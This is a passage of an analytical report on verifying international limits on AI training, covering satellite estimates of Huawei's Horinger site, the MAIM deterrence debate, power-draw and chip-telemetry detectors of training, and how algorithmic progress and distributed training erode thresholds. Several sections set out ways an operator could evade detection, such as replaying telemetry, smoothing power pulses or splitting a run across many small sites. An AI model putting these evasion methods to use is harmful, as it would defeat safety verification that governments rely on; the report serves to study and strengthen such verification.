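The analysts estimated the number of chips in use from Huawei's estimated sales, allowing a four-month lag before use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together make up the 81,000 H100e given earlier. The 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so if a treaty capped sites at 100,000 H100e, the estimate would be too uncertain to show whether Huawei was complying.

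Even that interval seems to assume that Huawei uses its own chips. Huawei's documents describe its own servers at Horinger, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but a verifier checking Huawei's statements would have to allow for faster chips, as at Zhangbei.

Cottier and Bye also checked their result against Huawei's total sales. Their estimate implies that Horinger had taken about 11 per cent of all the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites. This check helps rule out an absurdly high answer, but it isn't independent, because they used the same sales estimates in deciding which chips to assume were there.

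The analysts had no permits to work from, but they relied on Chinese disclosures. A local government announced that the fourth building had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September 2026, and Epoch AI used this to estimate that the building would start operating in December. The occupancy figure was also public. Without such disclosures, the analysts could still have counted cooling towers but would have had to guess how full the buildings were.

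Ownership can be harder to establish than size. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e, but identifies ByteDance only as a possible owner of the chips. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or exceed Horinger, the VNET site and Huawei's site in Wuhu. Their search suggests that large sites can be found in the expected places, but it doesn't rule out a large site elsewhere.

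### Threats that depend on seeing a rival's compute

Some strategists would use this kind of monitoring to back up threats, with or without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to achieve dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, missiles. Each state would expect this and so hold back. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after a nuclear attack, but MAIM's sabotage is meant to come before the rival succeeds. A state therefore has to know what its rival is building while there is still time to stop it.

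In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. He warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until too late. When officials are unsure, they may prefer to attack early, and if each side expects the other to think this way, both have a reason to strike first.

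Arnold's main complaint is that compute is a poor measure of progress, even if a state can observe it well. DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. If training took the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP mentioned earlier, about 1,150 H100s could have done it in 100 days, using little more than 1 MW. A verifier who watched only sites above 10 MW could have missed the training run.

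He also expects that intelligence agencies won't be able to keep up, because progress will come in fast bursts and research will be spread over too many laboratories. He counts at least a dozen developers of frontier models in the United States. Spying on them could cause a crisis, because information that shows how far a rival has got may also help the spying country catch up. Arnold thinks China can spy more easily than the United States, because American laboratories have poor security and Chinese companies work closely with their government.

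Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopted their proposal, MAIM, because states would still fear each other and might attack on bad information. They say MAIM would at least add agreed escalation steps, regular communication and eventually verification. They also argue that frontier development requires billions of dollars of hardware in data centres so large and hot that owners can't easily protect them from attack, and that most forecasts put months to years between automating AI research and reaching superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

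Their point about large data centres fits the evidence on sites of 100,000 H100e or more. Satellite monitoring might also be fast enough if the process takes years. At Horinger, the image that showed a crane still over Building 4 was taken more than two months before the one that showed the building running. A state that relied on such images could lose much of its warning time if the process took only a few months.

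The reply is less convincing on what a state should look for. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of developing their successors. A data centre doing this could look the same from above as one answering customers' questions. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly criticises the red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague red lines, as it does for cyberattacks on power grids, and that talks and inspections could make the lines more precise over time.

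Vague red lines are more of a problem when the evidence is also poor. In the false-alarm example, a single search method produced about 50 false alarms for every four or five correct ones. A false alarm under a treaty would lead to an unnecessary inspection and perhaps an apology, but under MAIM it could lead to an attack on a data centre that was doing nothing wrong, and possibly retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of hitting data centres that only run consumer services, and want states to develop ways to tell the difference. Until then, a state would need much stronger evidence for sabotage than for an inspection, and satellite images of cooling equipment would not be enough.

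## Can power draw show whether chips are training a model?

A meter on a data centre's power supply can probably show that a large training run is under way, if it takes at least two readings a second and nothing smooths the power before it reaches the meter. So far, researchers have shown this only in simulation. Measurements on a real chip are more convincing, but they need a probe inside the server. Neither method reliably measures the size of a run that its operator wants to hide.

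A limit on total capacity, such as a cap on a site's size or speed, applies whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Enforcing a ban on large training runs requires telling the two uses apart. A 100 MW site full of H100s can do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Under the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, the site could serve customers for years, but it would break the rule after three days of training a single model.

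### Why training has a rhythm

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Each chip uses its share of the data to calculate how the model's weights should change. The chips then exchange their results so they all apply the same update, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. They use much more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the calculating phase at 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle.

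Chips that serve customers have no such common schedule. Requests arrive at random, and the software adds new ones and removes finished ones at every step, so their power draw fluctuates at many speeds at once.

Power engineers mostly regard the rhythm as a nuisance. Meta reported in 2024 that when it trained Llama 3.1, tens of thousands of chips could change their power use at the same time, shifting the data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply, estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might use 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while exchanging results, a drop of 80 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent in Ko and Zhu's model.

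The rhythm also seems to reach the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that a year of recordings by Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, contained a cycle of about 0.4 hertz (Hz), or one swing every two and a half seconds. Engineers first mistook it for a grid stability problem and later traced it to computing work.

### Measurements on chips

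In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. For each of 17 openly available language models, they recorded inference ten times and each of three forms of training ten times. The other 250 recordings were of 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their detector first classifies a recording as AI or non-AI work, then classifies AI work as training or inference. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not been trained on.

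This detector could not rely on the rhythm in a cluster's power draw, because a single chip has no others to exchange results with. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's weights. Power dips because the chip spends most of the update moving data to and from memory. Chips never update weights during inference. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording included at least one complete update. Some real runs may go longer than five seconds between updates, but a verifier could record for longer.

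The researchers also made 680 recordings in which the operator tried to disguise training as inference, using four strategies. They trained the detector on three of these at a time and tested it on the one it had not seen. It caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training for three of the strategies, but between 48 and 88 per cent for the other, depending on the model. Adding a rule specifically for detecting the dip raised that figure to at least 98 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers wrote the rule after seeing what the detector missed, and a real operator would not reveal its methods in advance. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

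Readings from a chip's own sensors can also indicate whether it is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine built-in sensors and counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent against the hardest disguises, which it had not seen before. It did best on disguised runs that used several chips, detecting at least 99.6 per cent of them. This multi-chip result is encouraging because exceeding even the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 290 H100s running for 100 days, although the largest test used only eight chips.

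The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of recordings that contained no training. In a data centre where 10,000 chips only served customers, it would flag roughly 300 of them at any time. If half the chips were training a model, it would flag about 5,100. A verifier should therefore look at how many chips the classifier flags and ignore isolated alarms.

The bigger weakness is that the operator's own software reports the readings. An operator could replay readings from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore apply to a hostile operator only if the chips have tamper-resistant reporting, which does not exist yet. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids this problem because it belongs to the verifier.

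### A meter on the whole building

A large data centre would need tens of thousands of such probes, or at least a good random sample. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests in simulation whether one meter on the building's supply could replace them.

In the simulated facility, one main job uses 90 per cent of the computing power. It is either inference or a training run based on Ko and Zhu's model. Four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adjust existing models, share the rest. The simulated meter takes 20 readings a second for five minutes and adds a little random noise.

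The rhythm of a real run wanders, because one overheated chip or a congested network can slow every step. The detector therefore splits the recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz stands out in each piece. It then looks for a path from piece to piece that stays strong without jumping around, a technique borrowed from sonar. The best path gets a score:

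Score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) / number of pieces

The detector reports training when the score exceeds a threshold that only 1 per cent of the inference recordings pass. It found at least 96 per cent of the training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency found 98 per cent when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 per cent when it varied by 0.4 Hz.

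The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. Averaging over τ seconds multiplies a swing of frequency f by

sin(πfτ) / (πfτ).

If power draw rises and falls once a second (1 Hz), averaging it over half a second keeps 64 per cent of the swing, while averaging over a full second removes the swing entirely because every reading covers one full cycle. In the simulation, one-second averaging cut detection to 32 per cent.

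Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding a training run, and only one hid a large share of the recordings. Its strongest form hid 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector still caught 87 per cent of these runs, with about one false alarm per thousand days of honest operation. In real training of a very small language model, this form also needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same quality, which would stretch a 100-day run to 193 days on the same chips. Another form needed 267 per cent more compute. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

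The 87 per cent is an average over runs with different rhythms. The detector identified many of them within an hour, but it would probably have missed 25 of the 200 however long it ran. An operator who knew which conditions best hid training could presumably evade detection more often than the average suggests.

### How far to trust the simulation

All of these detection rates come from simulated power. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements but could not check it against a whole data centre, because companies keep that data private. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. Inference in a real data centre might be more regular than in their model, which could cause more false alarms. Ansari noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that no published study had measured how often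 power-based detection of training raises a false alarm. The simulation is a start, but the researchers chose its 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and the rate in a real data centre could be higher.

Grid engineers have a similar problem. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how data centres behave electrically and found no model of a particular site that had passed a test against a new, measured disturbance. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), an open collection of power recordings from real GPUs, should help, but it does not yet include training across several servers or measurements of whole buildings.

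The simulation also provides little evidence about small runs inside large sites. Kimpson and colleagues did test runs that used as little as 20 per cent of the computing power, but they gave the rest to other training and fine-tuning. A run just large enough to break the draft treaty's limit in 100 days needs about 0.3 MW, or about 0.3 per cent of the power at a 100 MW site. If that site mostly served customers, nothing in the simulation suggests that a meter on the whole building would detect the run.

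Other regular loads can set off the detector. For example, some companies process large batches of requests overnight, which can produce a cycle like that of training. Power-management circuits on an A100 produce a weak oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, a range that includes the frequency Dominion recorded. Kimpson and colleagues expect such oscillations to matter less in a large cluster, because the chips' circuits aren't synchronised. A verifier could list a site's known oscillations in advance, but an operator who had the list could adjust a training run to match one of them.

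Ordinary engineering may be a bigger threat to the method than deliberate disguise. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that evens out the power use of a real training cluster, and reports that the pulses from training disappeared completely. EasyRider would do something similar with hardware in each rack, so that the power drawn from the grid would change only gradually, over tens of seconds. Utilities are starting to demand such smoothing. Southern Company, which supplies much of the American South-East, limits swings between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW. The 50,000-GPU job described earlier would probably exceed that limit, so its operator could have a legitimate reason to remove the pulses.

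If batteries smooth the power draw, a verifier can put the meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. Moving the meter doesn't help if software makes the chips use extra power during the pauses. Some trace of training might still survive, since the detector caught every simulated run in which the operator raised the power during the pauses, but this is a guess until someone tests the detector on recordings from a smoothed cluster.

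### How much training took place

Detecting a run is only part of the task, because every proposed ban allows training below some limit. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier doesn't estimate the number of operations. Another experiment did, using two older Nvidia V100 chips and 88 versions of a small training job. The basic method works backwards from energy:

Operations = (energy used − idle and overhead energy) / energy per operation

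The experimenter set the constants using two thirds of the versions and tested the estimate on the rest. The median error was 12.9 per cent with power alone. Adding data on memory use and traffic between the chips made the simple formula slightly worse, but a small neural network that used all three cut the median error to 10.4 per cent. When the experimenter altered the jobs to mislead the estimate, the median error rose to about 25 per cent, and the worst estimate was 41 per cent too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP appear to be at the draft treaty's limit. The same person designed both the estimator and the attacks, so an independent opponent might find more effective attacks.

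The main difficulty is that the energy per operation isn't fixed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on an A100. With 16-bit numbers, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. An operator can do its declared work at the cheap end of this range, but the verifier has to accept a total at the expensive end, because an honest operator might have used that much. The difference leaves room for hidden work:

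Hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × (2.19 − 1.10) + uncertainty in overhead) / energy per hidden operation

The lowest-energy operations they measured, on 8-bit numbers, need about 0.51 picojoules each. If the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, the first term allows hidden work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 ≈ 0.90 of full capacity, and the overhead adds about 0.26. The total, 1.16, exceeds the chip's capacity for 16-bit operations, but it is possible because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

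This is a worst case that real hardware may never reach. In a test, the researchers hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run. That result also overstates the danger to a limit on training, because the hidden work used 8-bit numbers, which they don't consider practical for training a frontier model. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, the worst case falls to 0.66.

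The worst case falls sharply, to 0.071, if the verifier repeats the declared work on its own chips, knows the original chip's clock speed, and can assume that the hidden work resembles the real language-model layers that the researchers measured. But there is no trustworthy way to observe the clock speed yet, and repeating the work helps very little without it. Wasil and colleagues' suggestion that energy measurements should be enough to estimate FLOP therefore seems reasonable if the operator is honest, but not if it is trying to cheat.

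### From the chip to the electricity bill

| | Probe on one chip | Meter on a building | Monthly electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | Up to 10 million a second | At least 2 a second | One total |
| What it can show | Whether that chip is training | Whether a large synchronised run dominates the site | A rough upper limit on all computing |
| Evidence | Recordings from one H200 | Simulation | Known energy use of chips |
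| Access needed | Inside the server, probably with inspectors on site | The verifier's own sealed meter on the supply cables | Records from the utility or the operator |

A monthly electricity bill can't show the repeated rise and fall in power draw during training, because it adds together about 2.6 million one-second cycles. It can still help check whether an operator has kept to a limit on total computing. A bill for 7,200 megawatt-hours over 30 days means an average draw of 10 MW, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, these chips could do roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, for training and inference combined. An operator with more efficient chips could do more with the same energy.

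Grid companies have recorders that are faster than billing meters. Some report 30 or 60 times a second, which is easily enough for the detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested. These recorders are outside the data centre, so a utility could look for training without entering the site. A foreign verifier would have to trust the utility's recordings or install its own recorders.

Even one reading a second may be useful if the grid company compares several places. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, look for substations whose loads rise and fall together for 10 to 30 seconds. They calculate how much of the total variation in load one common pattern explains. With three substations, this share is a third if the loads are unrelated and 1 if they move in perfect step. In tests on a simulated grid with three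 AI data centres, the method distinguished synchronised periods from normal ones much better than chance. Comparing substations this way might reveal one training run spread over several sites, which a meter on a single building could not.

### When training looks like inference

A more basic objection is that training and inference are becoming harder to separate. Many developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, so for much of the training run the chips do the same work as chips that serve customers.

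Rahman and Tajdari's energy argument is a partial reply. Working out how to change the weights takes twice as much calculation as running the model forwards, so training on a piece of text takes three times as much as inference on the same text. An operator can't train without this extra work. But the argument covers only the text the model trains on. Suppose a developer trains a model on one in every ten pieces of text it writes. If writing one piece takes one unit of calculation, writing ten takes ten units and training on one takes three, so inference makes up 10/13, or 77 per cent, of the total.

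The brief dip that Gargiulo and Kulp found is a better clue here, because reinforcement learning still has to update the weights. But a probe would detect the dip only on the chips that do the updating, and a developer can generate the answers on other chips, perhaps in another building. No power measurement could distinguish those chips from ones that serve customers, because both do the same kind of work.

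Negotiators could partly address this by counting towards the limit all the computing that goes into a model, including what it uses to generate answers during training. The verifier would then need records or inspectors to find out where those answers went. A cap on total capacity would remove the need to distinguish training from other uses, but it would also restrict the services customers use every day.

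## Will the footprint stay informative as chips and training methods change?

Satellites and meters should keep revealing the largest AI data centres, but they will become less useful for detecting a developer who only wants to match today's models. Better chips let a 100 MW site do about 40 per cent more computation each year. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given capability, perhaps by two thirds a year, and a developer may be able to split a training run across several sites.

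### More calculation per watt

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that leading chips become roughly 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. It also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies an improvement of only 29 per cent a year. The higher figure looks more reliable because Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the same rate with a doubling time of two years, which is consistent with it.

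Data-centre records point the same way. Since 2024, the compute of the largest site has doubled every seven months, Epoch AI finds, while the record for IT power has doubled every ten months. Compute per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown each year by a factor of

2^(12/7) / 2^(12/10) ≈ 3.3 / 2.3 ≈ 1.4.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives slightly slower growth for OpenAI, whose power capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold a year.

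Suppose a treaty caps a site at 100 MW, enough for about 100,000 H100e at 1 kW each. If the owner fills the site with the best available chips three years later, it will hold

100,000 × 1.4³ ≈ 274,000 H100e.

In 100 days, the site could then do 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost enough to break the highest proposed limit, instead of 3.5 × 10²⁶. The cooling equipment might not change, since the new chips would give off the same heat. The increase would probably come in jumps, because owners don't replace their chips every year. Epoch AI found that leading chips were still training frontier models a median of 3.9 years after their release.

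Lowering the cap by 29 per cent a year, to 71, 51 and then 36 MW, would hold constant the compute of a site that keeps its chips up to date, but it would force owners of older chips to switch some of them off. A cap in H100e would be fairer, though the verifier would then need to know which chips the site contained.

Even H100e miss some of the improvement, because they measure only peak arithmetic speed. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, also depend on memory and on communication between chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold. An average H100e could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

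The 40 per cent trend may not last, because part of the past gain came from using less precise numbers. Chip designers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so they have little room to go lower.

### Less calculation for the same ability

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. Anson Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds roughly to the range of two- to sixfold a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

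*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running models to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. It includes only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removes the effect of falling hardware costs. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but a model that is cheaper to run isn't necessarily cheaper to train.

Direct comparisons between models suggest faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. The median reduction was about tenfold a year, but reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the researchers call the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16- to 60-fold a year. Its author, Aaron Scher, expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval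 from 2 to 200. One commenter on the LessWrong version found such numbers plausible for the cost of reaching a benchmark score but too high for algorithmic progress.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by almost a factor of ten. A threefold rate is a reasonable central assumption, but a treaty should allow for faster progress. Scher measures how quickly latecomers can match an existing model, which is what a cheater would be trying to do. A latecomer can learn from the published methods and outputs of the models it is copying.

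If algorithms improve threefold a year, the 100 MW site gains a factor of 27 from algorithms and 2.7 from chips in three years, for a combined factor of 74. It could then train a model that would need 7.4 GW with today's chips and methods. The combined factor would be about 22 if algorithms improved twofold a year and 2,700 if they improved tenfold.

Negotiators would have to lower the training limit in step with algorithmic progress to keep the same abilities out of reach. The table starts from the highest proposed ban threshold and assumes threefold algorithmic progress, 100-day training runs and the best chips of each year.

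| Years from now | Limit on a training run | H100e needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 97,000 | 69 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 16 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11,000 | 4 MW |

The power falls below 10 MW, where satellite searches become unreliable, after

ln(290 / 10) / ln(1.4 × 3) ≈ 2.3 years,

or around spring 2029. With twofold algorithmic progress it would take 3.3 years, and with tenfold progress 1.3 years. A cheater with only old chips would stay visible a little longer, since 11,000 H100s would still need about 11 MW in the third year.

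The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is already far below what satellites can find. Its other threshold, which leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, would become less effective as training methods improve. If training efficiency tripled every year, 16 H100s could do in about two years and eight months what takes 290 today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of monitored compute has to grow over time or be large from the start.

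### Whether a cap would slow the algorithms down

The table may be too pessimistic about small training runs, because many past improvements helped large runs more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain over a decade to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which nearly all current language models are based. It estimates that the switch cut the compute needed 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but by less at smaller scales. Improvements that work equally well at any scale cut it only 2.6-fold. The paper puts the total gain at about 3,400-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in Ho and colleagues' study.

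*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme version of this, in which capability depends on training compute *T* and the quality of the algorithms *A*:

Capability = *T* × *A* while *A* is smaller than *T*, and *T*² after that.

If a treaty holds *T* constant, progress stops once *A* reaches *T*. But under a long-lasting cap, researchers might shift to getting more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

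This argument offers little reassurance about the highest limit. Even after three years, the training run in the table is nearly 3,000 times as large as the one for which the study calculated the 352-fold saving, so scale-dependent improvements could still help it a lot. The argument is more useful for the draft treaty, whose monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP.

Negotiators could also restrict the research itself, as the draft treaty would. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks a restriction of this kind would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months, because discoveries are hard to undo. Inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a state might struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Barnett concedes that researchers could move to uncooperative countries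 and that the restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems did the research. That second problem is already serious, because AI does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories.

### Training across several sites

A cap on the size of a site limits a training run only if the run has to fit in one place. Developers may stop training at a single site for ordinary commercial reasons. Ostrovsky notes that the largest US power plant can produce around 7 GW, while training a frontier model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade. Companies could reach that level by linking several data centres with fibre-optic cable. Each data centre would still be enormous, so a verifier could find them all and add up their capacity.

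Someone trying to hide a run would want many small sites instead. The chips would exchange results over slower connections and spend more time waiting. How much more depends on the training method and the connections. If the chips lost a fifth of their time, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take about 363,000 H100s rather than 290,000, spread across 37 sites of just under 10 MW each.

Using so many sites is risky for the cheater, because a verifier who found one could expose the whole project. If the verifier had only a 10 per cent chance of finding each site, independently of the others, the probability of missing all 37 would be 0.9³⁷, or about 2 per cent. Every site would also need its own staff, equipment and power connection.

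Distributed training is a bigger threat to low limits. With the same loss of efficiency, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would need 23 clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty and to fit in an ordinary office building. An inspector who found one would have no violation to report without evidence that it was working with the others.

Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, and the weights of the largest open models take up around 1,000 gigabytes. Training usually needs several times as much memory as the weights alone, so a single cluster of this size could not easily train such a model. A memory limit could therefore help, though a developer might train a smaller model or split a large one between clusters, which would slow training further.

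Internet providers could also look for the traffic between clusters, but Barnett thinks a competent adversary might be able to disguise it. Lowering the limit from 16 chips would make a hidden run harder to assemble, but it would also make inspections more intrusive. A limit of eight would apply to someone who owns a single ordinary H100 server and one extra chip.

### Counting chips instead of searching for sites

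Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as thresholds fall, tracking chips remains much more effective than searching for sites. A register lists every chip wherever it is, so splitting a cluster between 37 buildings doesn't remove any chips from the register. Monitoring inside declared data centres also works chip by chip. Lower thresholds make both methods more expensive, because more owners have enough chips to break the agreement, but there is no particular size at which either method fails.

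This is a good answer to the problem of distributed training, but algorithmic progress still makes the count harder. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days needs 0.6 per cent of the 45 million or so H100e expected by the end of 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and the threshold falls as in the table, a cheater in three years will need 11,000 H100e out of roughly 650 million, or less than 0.002 per cent. To rule out a violation, the count would have to be about 400 times as accurate as today. Estimates based on chip makers' revenue would be far too imprecise, so the verifier would need to track individual chips.

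The number of physical chips would be smaller still. Epoch AI finds that the performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If chips improved on those at Abilene at that rate for three more years, each would provide about ten H100e, and the cheater would need only around 1,000 chips, or 15 of today's racks. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that taking chips in transit gets easier as the number required falls.

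More people could afford them too. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 290,000 H100e cost roughly $4 billion. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If that continued and algorithms improved threefold each year, the chips would cost about $50 million in three years, excluding buildings and power. A verifier would then have to worry about many companies and criminal groups as well as states.

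Koopmanschap and Barten's argument also covers only AI accelerators. As the necessary compute falls, consumer graphics cards might become good enough, and nobody proposes to register all of those. A smaller, cruder secret chip factory could become useful too, though Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to remain easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

### Whether growth makes the frontier easier to see

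Growth makes the frontier more visible. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown faster, by about fivefold a year since 2020.

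Much of this growth goes into very large buildings. The largest known site had 80,000 H100e in August 2024. *Trends in AI* now puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million, though Epoch AI's figures for individual sites give about 1.1 million. *Trends in AI* also projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach 3.7 million by January 2028. A developer that wanted to overtake all others by the usual methods would have to build a site so large that it would be hard to miss in satellite images.

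The same growth does little to stop others from catching up. If training a model now takes 1 GW for 100 days, chips and algorithms improving at the rates in the table would cut the power needed to below 10 MW in about 3.2 years. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, it would take 1.7 years. Satellites could therefore identify the first developers to reach a new ability, and those close behind, but probably not someone who got there four years later. This makes them much more useful for an agreement to stop the frontier from advancing than for a permanent ban on a fixed level of ability.

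Large legal data centres also give a cheater more places to hide a training run. The 11,000 H100e needed in the third year would be about 1 per cent of Colossus 2, and a power meter on a building that size might not reveal the run among other work.

The size of a developer's data centre matters much less once it has finished training a dangerous model. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Its owner can also copy the weights, and other countries could never be sure that every copy was gone. Barnett therefore thinks preventing the training is far easier than containing the trained model.

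Even if training stops, the growing stock of chips can weaken an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it secretly resumed development. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have many more chips. The leader would have less time to discover the cheating and respond, so deterring cheating would take more monitoring.

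In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. They assume that compute doubles every six months, which is faster than recent growth. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months. An agreement that also limited chip production would slow compute growth further, and a verifier could check that limit at a small number of factories.
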